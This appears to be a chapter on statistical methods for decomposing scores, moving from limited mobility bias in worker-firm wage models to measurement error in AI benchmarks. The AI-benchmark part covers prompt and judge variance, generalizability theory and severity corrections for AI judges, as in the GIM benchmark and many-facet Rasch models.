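They also compare estimates for five countries before and after correcting for the bias, using six years of data for each. The firms' share of the variance of log wages ranged from 12% to 24% before the correction and from 5% to 17% after it. The covariance was negative in three of the five countries before the correction. It was positive in all five afterwards, contributing 4% to 13% of the variance. Early applications often found little or no sorting, and much of that finding seems to have resulted from having too few movers.

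Some quantities, such as the difference in average premium between multinational and national firms, are much less affected, because the noise in individual firms' premiums tends to average out over large groups.

### Corrections and their costs

The trace correction, which Andrews and colleagues proposed in 2008, subtracts the expected bias. The pattern of moves determines how strongly errors in wages affect the estimated effects, so the analyst needs only the variance of the errors to calculate the bias in each variance and covariance. The correction is named after the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal) used in the calculation, which can be very slow for large datasets. It also assumes that all errors have the same variance.

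Leave-out estimation, which Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten introduced in 2020, drops that assumption. It estimates a separate error variance for each wage by comparing the wage with a prediction from all the other data. This works only if the network stays connected without the omitted data, so the analyst has to discard firms connected to the rest by a single link. The analyst also has to decide how much to leave out at a time. In the 24-year records from the three states, Abowd and McKinney found a worker variance of 0.060 and a correlation of 0.18 when they left out one year's wage at a time. When they left out a whole job at a time, the variance was 0.017 and the correlation 0.36. Omitting whole jobs guards against errors that persist throughout a worker's time in a job, but it can use only workers with more than one employer, who may be unusual.

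Both methods correct the variances and the covariance, but neither provides the more accurate estimates for individual firms that someone ranking firms would want.

Correlated random effects, which gave each group its own mean in the two-group example, can do both. Here the analyst estimates a few parameters for the joint distribution of worker and firm effects, including some for sorting, and combines that distribution with each firm's data. But the analyst has to choose a form for the distribution, and that form may be wrong.

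Cheng, Ho and Schorfheide (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility*, developed a version of this approach that is less sensitive to a wrong choice, and applied it to pupils and teachers. In their prior distribution, a pupil's effect and a teacher's effect are correlated in proportion to how often the two were matched, and a single parameter φ sets the strength of that correlation. When φ is zero, the prior is the same as in ordinary crossed random effects. Without shrinkage, the method gives the fixed-effects estimates. They choose φ and the amount of shrinkage by minimising an estimate of the average squared error that is unbiased even when the prior is wrong.

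They tested the method on simulated data with 40,000 pupils and 4,000 teachers in 200 schools over two years, with 5% of teachers changing schools. The true correlation between pupil and teacher effects was 0.15. Fixed effects gave an estimate of −0.23, and the new method gave 0.19. When 12% of teachers changed schools, the fixed-effects estimate rose to 0.02, well below the true value of 0.14. In most simulations, the new method at least halved the typical error in teachers' estimated effects compared with fixed effects. A standard method that shrinks teacher effects but ignores unobserved differences between pupils did only slightly better than fixed effects under weak sorting, and could do worse under strong sorting.

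Choosing the parameters by maximum likelihood, as standard mixed-effects software does, also worked less well than the new method. In the simulation with the strongest sorting, the true variances were 0.60 for pupils and 0.06 for teachers. Maximum likelihood gave 0.38 and 0.14, even though the prior allowed for sorting, while the new method gave 0.63 and 0.05.

In real data on 41,243 North Carolina pupils and 5,332 teachers, the correlation was −0.28 with fixed effects and 0.12 with the new method. Of the 1,066 teachers whom fixed effects placed in the bottom fifth, only 631 stayed there under the new method, and 23 moved to the top fifth.

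The method's guarantee applies only to the average error over all teachers, not to the error for a particular teacher, and the method still requires a connected network.

### Do mixed-effects methods avoid the bias?

Abowd and McKinney argue that well-implemented mixed-effects methods, which treat worker and firm effects as random and the coefficients for characteristics such as experience as fixed, do not suffer from limited mobility bias. Shrinkage limits how far any single job can move the estimates, so a firm with one mover no longer gets an extreme estimated premium.

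The argument is correct about the noise, but the method assumes that the effects are unrelated to who works where, and that assumption failed in the two-group example. Abowd and McKinney acknowledge that shrinkage introduces its own bias. In the simulations described earlier, sorting distorted the estimated correlation between worker and firm effects as well as their spread. The table gives the median estimates of that correlation, with six years of data.

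| True correlation | Fixed effects | Mixed effects | Leave-out estimation (whole jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

Whenever there was sorting, mixed effects underestimated it by more than uncorrected fixed effects did. The comparison somewhat favored fixed effects, because the simulated network was well connected. It had only 40 firms for 2,000 workers, so fixed effects estimated the firm premiums precisely.

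The real data were less well connected, and mixed effects did better there. In a three-year extract from the three states, the estimated correlation was 0.04 with fixed effects, 0.12 with mixed effects and 0.18 to 0.20 with leave-out estimation. If the leave-out figures are right, mixed effects removed roughly half of the bias.

An analyst also cannot tell from a mixed-effects estimate whether the true correlation is below 0.4, the limit Abowd and McKinney recommend. In the six-year simulations the estimate never exceeded 0.34, and it was almost the same for a true correlation of 0.8 as for one of 0.4. The analyst needs a separate estimate, such as the leave-out figures Abowd and McKinney calculated for their own data, which were at most 0.36.

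Stronger sorting does seem to occur. *High Wage Workers Work for High Wage Firms* (Borovičková and Shimer, 2019) applied a different estimator to Austrian records and found a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6, where fixed effects suggested none. An analyst who relied on the fixed-effects estimate would have judged mixed effects safe to use for Austria.

### How much weight direct moves carry

Huang, Lamadon and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Firm Effects Add Up?* that the difference between two firms' estimated premiums mostly describes workers other than those who move between the two firms. They measure each move by the average change in pay of the workers who made it, minus the average change for those who stayed at the original firm. Once they adjust for trends in stayers' pay, the estimated difference between two firms is a weighted average over chains of moves that lead from one firm to the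 other, with positive weights that add up to one.

Huang and colleagues calculated these weights for Italian records from the Veneto region in 1999 and 2001, covering 660,017 workers and 42,492 firms. For 100 pairs of firms, drawn with larger firms more likely to be chosen, direct moves had a weight of 0.000. Most pairs have no direct moves, but even among 100 pairs that did, the weight was only 4.8%, plus 2% for moves in the opposite direction. For the first 100 pairs, 90.3% of the weight was on chains through at least one firm in a different industry from both ends, even with only six broad industries. The weights are not unique, and they chose the set that gave such chains as little weight as possible.

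Least squares can reasonably give direct moves low weight. Suppose one worker has moved directly between two firms, and ten separate two-step chains also join them, with one mover at each step. Each chain has twice the variance of the direct move, so it gets half the weight, and the direct move gets 1/(1 + 10 × ½), or 17% of the total. If additivity and exogenous mobility hold, every chain has the same expected total as the direct move, and averaging over many of them reduces the noise.

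If these assumptions fail, different chains give different answers, and the estimate depends on which chains happen to exist. Huang and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that all chains between the same two firms agree (p = 0.007). For one pair of large firms, workers who moved directly gained 0.46 relative to those who stayed, while the adjusted estimate from all the chains was 0.08. A single comparison like this is noisy, and in a dataset this large the test could reject because of fairly small disagreements. Still, the result fits the Swedish evidence. An additive decomposition can describe the overall variance of wages well and still be wrong about the difference between two particular firms.

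The test can also detect disagreements that appear only in longer loops, which the comparison of opposite moves misses because it involves only trips from one group of firms to another and back. Huang and colleagues suggest averaging over a restricted set of chains, such as those that change industry at most once. This relies on weaker assumptions but leaves less data for each comparison.

### From labour markets to AI evaluation

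The same decomposition applies to AI models and benchmarks, with these substitutions:

| Labour economics | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Worker | AI model |
| Worker effect | Ability |
| Firm | Benchmark |
| Firm premium | How easy the benchmark is |
| Log wage | Score, usually on the logit scale |
| Move between two firms | Shared evaluation: one AI model has scores on both benchmarks |
| Error | Luck in a particular run, or an unusual fit between an AI model and a benchmark |
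| Exogenous mobility | Which benchmarks an AI model has scores on is unrelated to that luck or fit |
| Too few movers | Too few AI models with scores on both benchmarks |

Testing a programming-tuned AI model only on programming benchmarks violates exogenous mobility, because the model's good fit to those benchmarks will look like general ability. Publishing only the scores that turned out well also violates it. Running strong models on hard benchmarks and weak models on easy ones does not violate it.

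The direction of sorting may differ from that in labour markets. If stronger AI models are tested on harder benchmarks, model ability and benchmark easiness are negatively correlated. Noise from too few shared evaluations makes the estimated covariance more negative, which exaggerates this sorting. In labour markets, the same downward bias hides the sorting of able workers into high-paying firms.

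Evaluators can also fill in missing links by running an AI model on every benchmark, if someone pays for it, whereas economists cannot send people to other firms to fill gaps in their data. A worker usually holds one job at a time, so bank lending is a closer parallel, since a firm can borrow from several banks at once. An AI model whose weights have not changed can be run on two benchmarks on the same day, while a worker's two wages come from different years and may differ for that reason alone. An evaluator can also choose at random which AI models to run on both benchmarks and then report all the scores, so that the choice of links does not depend on luck or fit.

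## Prompts, temperatures and judges crossed in full: the Total Evaluation Error study

An evaluator with a large enough budget can avoid missing links by running every combination. If three AI judges mark every answer under each of five prompts, all three have marked the same answers under the same instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used this design in several settings. Messing's framework, total evaluation error, applies generalizability theory to AI evaluation, with a G-study followed by a D-study. Full crossing lets the analyst separate the effects, but it doesn't establish how far results from three judges and five prompts apply to others.

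### Random and fixed facets

Messing's decomposition of a single score is:

score = μ + item + prompt + temperature + judge + pairwise interactions + residual

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly an AI model picks its words. The decomposition includes every pairwise interaction except temperature-by-judge.

Items, prompt wordings and repeated runs are random effects. Another evaluator could have picked different questions or worded the instructions differently, and Messing wants an average over those alternatives. Temperature and judge are fixed effects, because the evaluator chose them and they are not a sample from any obvious population. The effect of temperature is also uneven. One study that Messing cites found no significant change in accuracy up to a temperature of 1.0 and a decline above it, so the spread of scores between 0, 0.7 and 1.0 would be a poor guide to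 scores at 1.5.

For an average over N items, V prompts, M judges and R runs at one temperature, the variance is:

σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(item×prompt)/(NV) + σ²(item×judge)/(NM) + σ²(prompt×judge)/(VM) + σ²(residual)/(NVMR)

(This omits two terms for interactions with temperature.) More runs shrink only the last term. More items shrink every term with an N in it, but not σ²(prompt)/V or the prompt-by-judge interaction.

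The formula treats judges as fixed, so it has no term for a judge's general severity. Messing recommends reporting separately how much the result changes with the judge. An evaluator can also estimate each judge's severity and subtract it, as the GIM benchmark does. To generalize the result to other judges, an evaluator has to add σ²(judge)/M, which widens the interval.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applies a fully crossed decomposition to classroom instruction and sorts the components by who can act on them. Developers can change the AI model and the prompt, but error from the items and the observers is common to every implementation. When that shared error is a large part of the total, rewriting the prompt will not help much.

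### What the components looked like

The table gives each component's share of the variance of a single score in three of Messing's applications, one of which used two scoring methods. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a program checked the answers, so the components include the AI models being tested instead of judges.

| Component | Safety | Ideology, rated 1 to 5 | Ideology, compared in pairs | MMLU |
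|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 22% | 72% | 13% | 50% |
| Item × judge (MMLU: item × AI model) | 44% | 13% | 30% | 21% |
| Judge (MMLU: AI model) | left out | 2% | 21% | 0.5% |
| Item × prompt | 4% | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| Residual | 28% | 9% | 31% | 20% |
| Everything else | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

In the safety application, three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) decided whether 141 answers to prompts from the AILuminate benchmark were safe. Each judge rated every answer eight times under each combination of five judging prompts and three temperatures, giving about 51,000 judgements. The estimated safe rate was 94.2%, plus or minus 2.8 points. The largest variance component, at 44%, was the item-by-judge interaction, meaning that the judges disagreed about which answers were unsafe.

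A component's share of a single judgement can be very different from its share of the error in the final average. Dividing each safety component by the number of conditions it averages over, the terms that shrink with more items come to

(22.1 + 44.2/3 + 4.0/5 + 28.5/120)/141 = 0.27

in percent of the single-judgement variance. If the remaining 1.2% is all prompt-by-judge interaction, it adds 1.2/15, or 0.08. A component that looks negligible in the table would then supply 23% of the variance of the average, because it averages over only 15 combinations of prompt and judge. This reading fits Messing's projections: doubling the items would cut the variance by 38.7%, and relying on one judge would increase it by 106%. Five more runs per judgement would change it by less than 0.1%.

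The 44% also depends on the scale. In a logit version of the same analysis, the item-by-judge share is 87%, because the safe rate is so close to 100%. Messing warns against carrying the exact shares over to benchmarks with other pass rates.

In the ideology application, four AI models wrote answers to political prompts, and the same three judges scored 150 items for conservatism. When the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, most of the variance came from real differences between the answers. Using one judge instead of three raised the variance of the average by 23% for these ratings and by 101% for pairwise comparisons.

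This seems to conflict with Anand's finding that pairwise comparison nearly removes the ceiling on reliability, but Anand measured how well judges rank AI models, and Messing's judges strongly preferred whichever answer came second. They chose it 81% of the time in a pilot and 66% after Messing balanced the order. Depending on the prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku preferred the first answer in 5% to 15% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22% to 34%, and Gemini in 55% to 71%. The judges differed so much that the overall average of 34% doesn't reflect a shared opinion, so Messing leaves this application out of the test of confidence intervals.

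On MMLU, three AI models answered 200 questions under five prompts and three temperatures, with eight runs each. Messing reports that using the projections to reallocate a fixed budget roughly halved the error measured against the answer key. The published variance components show how a reduction of that size can arise. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,600 answers from one AI model on 200 questions. With one prompt and eight runs, the variance of the average is 2.4% of the single-answer variance, and 2.0 of those 2.4 points come from the choice of prompt. With eight prompts and one run each, the variance of the average drops to 0.62% of the single-answer variance. The standard error therefore falls by about half with the same number of answers, even though prompts account for only 2% of the variance of a single answer.

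The fourth application compared AI judges with people. Nine human raters and three AI judges classified 50 responses about state institutions as propaganda or not. On average, a single configuration of prompt, judge and temperature agreed with the human majority 76.3% of the time. Averaging over configurations raised this to 80.2%, which beat 73% of randomly drawn single configurations. The gain is small, at about two of the 50 responses. Disagreement between configurations also showed where the errors were, which may be more useful. The AI judges always matched the human majority on the third of responses with the least disagreement, but only 55% of the time on the third with the most.

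### Why more items can make an interval worse

If an evaluator scores N items with one prompt, one judge and one temperature, the usual standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √N. But the prompt, the judge and the temperature shift all N scores together. This shift doesn't show up in the spread of the scores, and adding items doesn't reduce it. As N grows, the confidence interval therefore narrows around a value that is still off by the same amount.

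Messing simulated this with components adapted from the ideology ratings, after scaling the prompt, judge and temperature effects to similar sizes. Scores within one configuration have a variance of about 0.12, and the common shift has a variance of 0.051, or a standard deviation of 0.23. The 95% interval extends 0.15 either side of the average with 20 items and 0.015 with 2,000. Because the interval narrows while the typical shift stays the same size, it contains the true value less often with more items. Coverage in the simulation was 45% with 20 items and 5% with 2,000, close to the values of about 48% and 5% calculated from the normal distribution.

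Using three prompts and including a prompt effect in the analysis kept coverage near 52%. Adding all three judges raised it to about 84%, and adding all three temperatures raised it to 95%. But the simulated judge effects were exactly −0.15, 0 and 0.15, so they cancelled when averaged over the three judges. The 95% figure is coverage of the average for those three judges. If they had been drawn from a larger population, their average would have had its own error.

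Messing also checked the intervals on real data, using each of the 45 combinations of prompt, judge and temperature as if it were the only one. The usual interval contained the average over all the combinations in 36 of 45 cases for safety and 22 for the ideology ratings. The corrected interval contained it in 42 cases for both. On MMLU, both intervals contained it in 42 cases, because prompts hardly affected two of the three AI models. This test is easier than it looks because the target average came from the same items, so a different draw of items, which both intervals allow for, could not cause a miss.

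### Prompts that ask for the same thing

Prompts can be treated as random draws only if they are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any scores, the analyst has no reason to expect one wording to score higher than another. Messing adds the practical conditions that the variants share the task, the output format and the mode of reasoning, and differ only in word choice and sentence structure. For example, a prompt that tells the AI model to think step by step and one that asks for an immediate answer differ in mode of reasoning, so they are not two wordings of the same prompt.

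If a variant asks a different question, its effect is counted in the prompt component as if it came from wording alone, and the average mixes answers to two questions. It can be hard to tell whether two prompts ask the same question. Messing gives "Is this post hateful?" and "Does this contain hate speech?" as examples of equivalent prompts, but a news report that quotes a slur arguably contains hate speech without being hateful.

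Kishore treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument, and advises fixing the marking rubric first and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent. Conversely, near-identical paraphrases hide variation that other evaluators' prompts would reveal, so Kishore recommends varying the output format, which Messing holds constant. Stanford AIMS Lab goes further and counts step-by-step instructions and switching from multiple-choice to open-ended answers as prompt sensitivity.

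These definitions can give very different results. Under Messing's definition, the prompt effect accounted for 0.5% of the variance on MMLU. Sclar and colleagues, whom Messing cites, found in 2024 that formatting choices alone could move accuracy by up to 76 points. An evaluator should decide which prompts other people might reasonably have used and sample from those. If users will meet only one output format, the effect of changing the format doesn't belong in the error.

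Messing's five prompts were the original benchmark prompt and four paraphrases written by an AI model. These may resemble each other more than wordings from different researchers would, so Messing treats the estimated prompt effect as a lower bound. In a simulation where some prompts were up to eight times as variable as others, the projections had a bias of under 2%. This is reassuring about prompts of uneven quality, but it doesn't cover a prompt whose wording changes the question.

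### Variances estimated from three or four levels

A fully crossed study can have 50,000 scores and still contain only three judges. Kishore's tutorial illustrates the consequences with simulated data in which 120 learners of English write to a professor to ask for more time on an assignment. Three AI raters score each request under four wordings of the rubric, with five runs each. Agreement between runs of the same configuration is 0.91 to 0.94, but the generalizability coefficient for a single rating is only 0.74 because other raters and wordings would have ordered the requests differently. Using five runs raises the coefficient to 0.78, compared with 0.88 for four ratings from two raters and two wordings.

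The variance component for prompts is 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The interval for raters, mentioned earlier, is wider still, from 0.020 to 4.136. Most of this width follows from the number of levels alone. Even if an analyst knew every level's effect exactly, and the effects were normally distributed, the interval for their variance would be:

| Number of levels | Lower end, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper end |
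|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.1 |

Kishore's suggestion of six to ten paraphrases makes sense because prompts are easy to add and the upper end falls quickly at first.

How much the width of the rater component's interval matters depends on how the scores are used. With four prompts, three raters and one run, the coefficient for absolute scores is 0.90. Moving the rater component from the lower to the upper end of its interval, with everything else fixed, lowers that coefficient from 0.92 to 0.43. The coefficient for ranking the requests stays at 0.93 because it excludes rater severity. A safety threshold is an absolute standard, so the poorly estimated rater component counts in full when scores are compared with one.

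Messing finds that three prompts are enough to keep the average bias in the prompt component below 4%. Overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel over many studies, but the estimate from a single study could still be far off. When a facet has three levels, Messing's 95% intervals contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time. Messing recommends correcting them with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new datasets from the fitted statistical model.

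The estimate can also be exactly zero. To estimate the variance between judges, the software in effect takes the variance of the judges' averages and subtracts the part that noise would produce. With three judges, the averages can easily lie closer together than expected from noise alone. The subtraction then gives a negative number, and the software reports zero. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated plant heights on two to eight mountains and found many such zeros when there were few mountains. With fewer than five, the variance estimates were biased towards zero. Discarding the datasets with a zero made matters worse, because the remaining estimates were too large. Rules of thumb for the minimum number of levels (here, mountains or judges) run from five in ecology to 30 or 50 in sociology, and Oberpriller and colleagues found no systematic analysis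 behind them.

Random effects can still be used when the facet is only a nuisance. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, simulated 90,000 datasets with three, five or ten sites. The variance between sites was underestimated, but the estimated effects of the variables of interest showed no noticeable bias, even with three sites. Similarly, when all the judges mark both of the AI models being compared, the judges' severity cancels out of the difference, so a poor estimate of the variance in severity does little harm. The judge-by-AI-model interaction, which CyclicJudge is designed to deal with, does not cancel, and Messing's framework leaves it out.

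Oberpriller and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the effect of temperature differed between mountains. When the software estimated a variance as zero, the analysis found a non-existent average effect about 10% of the time instead of 5%. They recommend starting with random effects and switching to fixed effects if the variance estimate is zero. Analysts can instead put a prior on the standard deviation between groups. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) recommends the half-t family when there are few groups. A prior can rule out implausibly large variances, but with three judges the result will depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

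### Are three judges a sample from anything?

A random effect for judges also assumes that the judges in the study resemble those left out. Evaluators usually pick judges by price, reputation and availability, and AI models from different companies may share training data, so three such judges are hardly independent draws.

Messing's own check shows how much the item-by-judge interaction depends on the choice of judges. On 24 safety items, it accounted for 24% of the variance with the original three judges, 28% with three open-weight judges and 61% with three newer closed models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Messing concludes that the judges' disagreement is real and does not come from mixing strong and weak judges. The check supports that conclusion, although 24 items are few. It also shows that no panel's share would have predicted the others' very well. Even the original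 panel's share was different on the 141 items, at 44%.

The usual confidence interval does not reflect this. In Kishore's data, the interval for the request-by-rater interaction is narrow, from 0.126 to 0.191, because 120 requests provide plenty of information about how these three raters disagree. The interval applies to other raters only if they disagree to the same extent.

With so few judges, it is usually better to treat judge as a fixed effect. The evaluator reports what this panel concluded and shows each judge's result separately. In the pairwise ideology data, that would have exposed the problem at once. In Kishore's example, treating the raters as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, much as fixing the topics did in Brennan's. But fixed effects give no basis for predicting a new group, which here means another judge, according to *A brief introduction to mixed effects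 modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*. Prompts are a better candidate for random effects, because an evaluator can write twenty wordings, have experts remove those that change the question, and draw at random from the rest.

Neither treatment deals with an error that all the judges share. Kishore built one into the simulation by making the AI raters, but not the human ones, reward longer requests. Each standard deviation of extra length added 0.23 points to the gap between the AI and human scores. The reliability figures and the usual checks of agreement with human raters did not reveal this bias, and part of the apparent variance between requests came from differences in their length. The bias showed up only when Kishore regressed the gap on length.

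## One severity estimate per judge: the GIM benchmark

An evaluator who treats judges as fixed can estimate how lenient each one is and subtract that estimate. Patel, Rezende and McClain did this for five AI judges in *GIM* (2026). GIM (Grounded Integration Measure) is a benchmark from Meta with 820 original problems that need little specialist knowledge but several kinds of reasoning at once. In one problem, a historian asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter of October 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which the United States didn't introduce until 1963, so the right answer is that the meeting probably never took place.

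Patel and colleagues tested 28 AI models, many of them at several thinking levels (settings for how much a model reasons before it answers). Including a pilot group of people working with AI, there were 53 configurations. For 528 of the problems, the judges mark answers against a rubric, typically with six criteria. A judge gives each criterion a score from 0 to 1 and a confidence from 0 to 1. The two are multiplied, and the answer's score is the average across criteria. A judge that finds every criterion fully met but reports a confidence of 0.9 for each therefore awards only 0.9, so a judge may seem severe partly because it is cautious about reporting high confidence.

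The first version, in May 2026, relied on one judge, Gemini 3 Flash. For a later revision, five judges marked every answer. After averaging repeated runs, Patel and colleagues had 203,800 scores, or 94% of the possible combinations of configuration, problem and judge. They put the scores on the logit scale and fitted this decomposition:

score = s(item) × [θ(AI model) − δ(item)] + γ(judge) + error

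Here θ is ability and δ is difficulty. The slope s, which testing specialists call discrimination, is how steeply an item's scores rise with ability. The offset γ is the judge's leniency, and the five offsets sum to zero.

### What the judges must have marked in common

Two judges can be compared wherever both have marked the same answer. Subtracting their expected scores for that answer gives

{s[θ − δ] + γ(1)} − {s[θ − δ] + γ(2)} = γ(1) − γ(2)

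Ability, difficulty and slope all cancel, so the quality of the answer doesn't matter. As with AI models and items, a chain of such links is enough to compare two judges, so the incidence graph of judges and answers only has to be connected. GIM easily meets this requirement, with about 40,000 shared scores for each pair of judges.

Judges who share no answers can still be linked, but this takes a stronger assumption. Suppose judge 1 marks AI model A on item 1 and AI model B on item 2, while judge 2 marks A on item 2 and B on item 1. If all slopes are equal, adding judge 1's two scores and subtracting judge 2's leaves twice the difference between their offsets, 2[γ(1) − γ(2)]. But if A is unusually good at item 1, that advantage distorts the estimated offsets, whereas it would cancel if both judges marked the same answer.

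Shared answers determine only the differences between offsets, because adding any number c to all five offsets and c/s to each item's difficulty leaves every expected score unchanged. Requiring the offsets to sum to zero sets the zero point at the average of the five judges, so zero means average severity for this panel only. Without Claude 4.5 Haiku, the most severe of the five, each of the other offsets would be 0.14 lower.

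### What a single judge hides

With only one judge, the same decomposition can be rewritten as

s[θ − δ] + γ = s[θ − (δ − γ/s)]

The analyst can estimate only the quantity in round brackets and will take it for the item's difficulty. A lenient judge makes every item look easier, and the analyst cannot detect this from the scores because the same judge gave all of them. The mistake is harmless as long as that judge marks every AI model, but if a different judge marks a new model, the difference in leniency biases the new model's estimated ability.

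Patel and colleagues measured the effect by estimating each configuration's ability from one judge's scores at a time, with and without that judge's offset. They then compared these estimates with the estimates from all five judges.

| Judge | Offset (score scale) | Average error in ability without the offset | Average error with the offset | Typical size of error with the offset | Largest change in rank |
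|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.56 | +0.36 | +0.04 | 0.16 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.49 | +0.32 | +0.05 | 0.15 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.30 | −0.15 | +0.02 | 0.12 | 3 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 3 |

The offsets span 1.10 logits. The errors in the table imply that one logit of leniency raises estimated ability by 0.56 logits, so the spread between judges corresponds to about 0.62 logits of ability. That is a little under a fifth of the 3.4 logits between the top and bottom of the leaderboard. Patel and colleagues describe the spread as about a third of the range of abilities, but this compares two different scales, because the offsets apply to scores and an item's slope converts ability into score.

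This is still enough to change the rankings. GPT 5.4 at its high thinking level ranks ninth. If Claude 4.5 Haiku had marked it and Gemini 3 Flash had marked all the others, with no offsets applied, it would have lost about 0.71 logits relative to them and dropped to 19th.

With the offsets, any one of the five judges places a configuration within about 0.13 logits of its position on the joint scale, on average, and within three ranks out of 53. This test slightly overstates the accuracy, because the scores being checked also helped set the scale. When Patel and colleagues left out each configuration in turn and placed it using the rest, its estimated ability never moved by more than 0.063 logits, so the placement of a new AI model should not be much less accurate.

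Little of the remaining error can be random scatter. Abilities estimated from one judge correlate with the joint estimates at 0.998 or higher, which limits the scatter to about 0.05 logits. Most of the rest probably comes from some judges spreading the AI models further apart than the panel does, and others less far apart. One offset per judge cannot correct this error, which will be largest for the strongest and weakest AI models.

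### The general form

GIM's decomposition is a close relative of the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989 for examinations with several examiners. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives its usual form. If P(k) is the probability that a judge puts an answer in category k of a rating scale, then

log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − λ − τ(k)

λ is the judge's severity, so it has the opposite sign to GIM's γ. The threshold τ(k) reflects how hard it is to get from category k − 1 to category k, and the thresholds need not be evenly spaced. If one judge is 0.69 logits more severe than another, their odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring grades are half the other judge's. Analysts can add terms for the prompt or the language. With two categories and no judge term, the formula reduces to the Rasch model for pass-or-fail items.

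In the many-facet model, all items have the same slope, so one logit of severity cancels exactly one logit of ability. In GIM, slopes differ between items and scores are treated as continuous, so its severity offsets need to be converted to the ability scale.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, use the many-facet form for AI judges and combine it with judges' choices of the better of two answers. A judge's severity does not affect these choices because it applies to both answers, but any favouritism towards particular AI models still does.

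Correcting for severity doesn't make judges agree about quality. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the many-facet model separately to eight human raters and 17 small open-weight AI judges, who had all marked the same 1,600 news summaries. With severity removed, the two groups' estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37. The correlation was 0.69 between the three expert raters and the seven largest judges, so much of the disagreement came from weak judges and untrained people.

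### Few judges with many scores, or many raters with few

Patel and colleagues treat judges as fixed because they want to publish a usable offset for each of five named judges. Another evaluator can then pick the cheapest judge, run it once and subtract its offset. Random effects would give almost the same five offsets, because shrinkage is negligible with about 40,000 scores per judge.

Human raters, by contrast, usually see only a few of the items. In *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), 221 language teachers and other specialists from 45 countries checked a benchmark on second-language teaching by rating how authentic its tasks were and how adequate the marking criteria were, on scales from 1 to 5. They gave 1,447 ratings of 474 tasks, which is 1.4% of the possible rater-task pairs, so each rater saw between six and seven tasks on average.

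With so little data on each person, a random effect is the natural choice. Edgell and colleagues estimated that stable differences in severity made up 27% of the variance in the authenticity ratings and 33% in the criteria ratings. For authenticity, the variance was 0.158 between raters and 0.436 within them. With these values, the shrinkage formula moves an average rater's estimated severity about 30% of the way towards the mean.

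The decomposition has no term for the tasks. Raters received tasks at random, but only within their areas of expertise, so if the tasks in one area were better than those in other areas, its specialists would look lenient. The percentages also depend on how much the tasks differed. The average ratings were 4.4 for authenticity and 4.2 for the criteria, and when nearly all tasks are good, they differ little, so differences between raters make up a larger share of the variance.

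### A judge from outside the panel

GIM has no offset for a sixth judge, and the five existing offsets don't determine one. Patel and colleagues state that their scale offers a choice of only these five judges. Treating the five as random draws from a population of judges with normally distributed offsets would give a 95% range for a sixth judge's offset of about 1.5 logits either side of zero. That is equivalent to 0.84 logits of ability in each direction, or half the distance between the top and bottom of the leaderboard.

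An evaluator can add a new judge by having it mark answers that already have a place on the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026, *Rating the Raters*) did this with nine AI raters and a hate speech scale built from human ratings. Each AI rater answered ten survey questions about each of 70 social media comments that more than 200 people had already rated. They fixed the values for the comments and questions at those estimated from human ratings, and estimated only the AI raters' severities and thresholds. All nine reported signs of hatefulness more readily than the median human rater.

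Those severities are averages over quite different questions. The AI raters were more likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" than their general severity predicted, but generally less likely to call a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal. The severities also depend on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine AI raters became significantly more severe, and their odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. An offset estimated under one prompt may therefore be wrong under another, even for the same judge.

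### Updates and withdrawals

An updated judge counts as a new judge on the scale, even if it keeps its old name. In GIM, Gemini 3 Flash is the most lenient judge on the panel, while the later Gemini 3.5 Flash is more severe than average. An evaluator who switched from the older version to the newer one without changing the offset would make every new AI model look about half a logit weaker.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied such changes in an audit of AI essay marking, and fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. (The evidence for this timing is Sunkavalli's own version-control record, because the copy on a public registry came later.) Twelve AI judges from four providers each marked 977 Portuguese essays three times. These were practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven of the judges also marked 1,400 English essays. The judges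 who marked a set marked every essay in it, so simple averages are enough to compare their severities.

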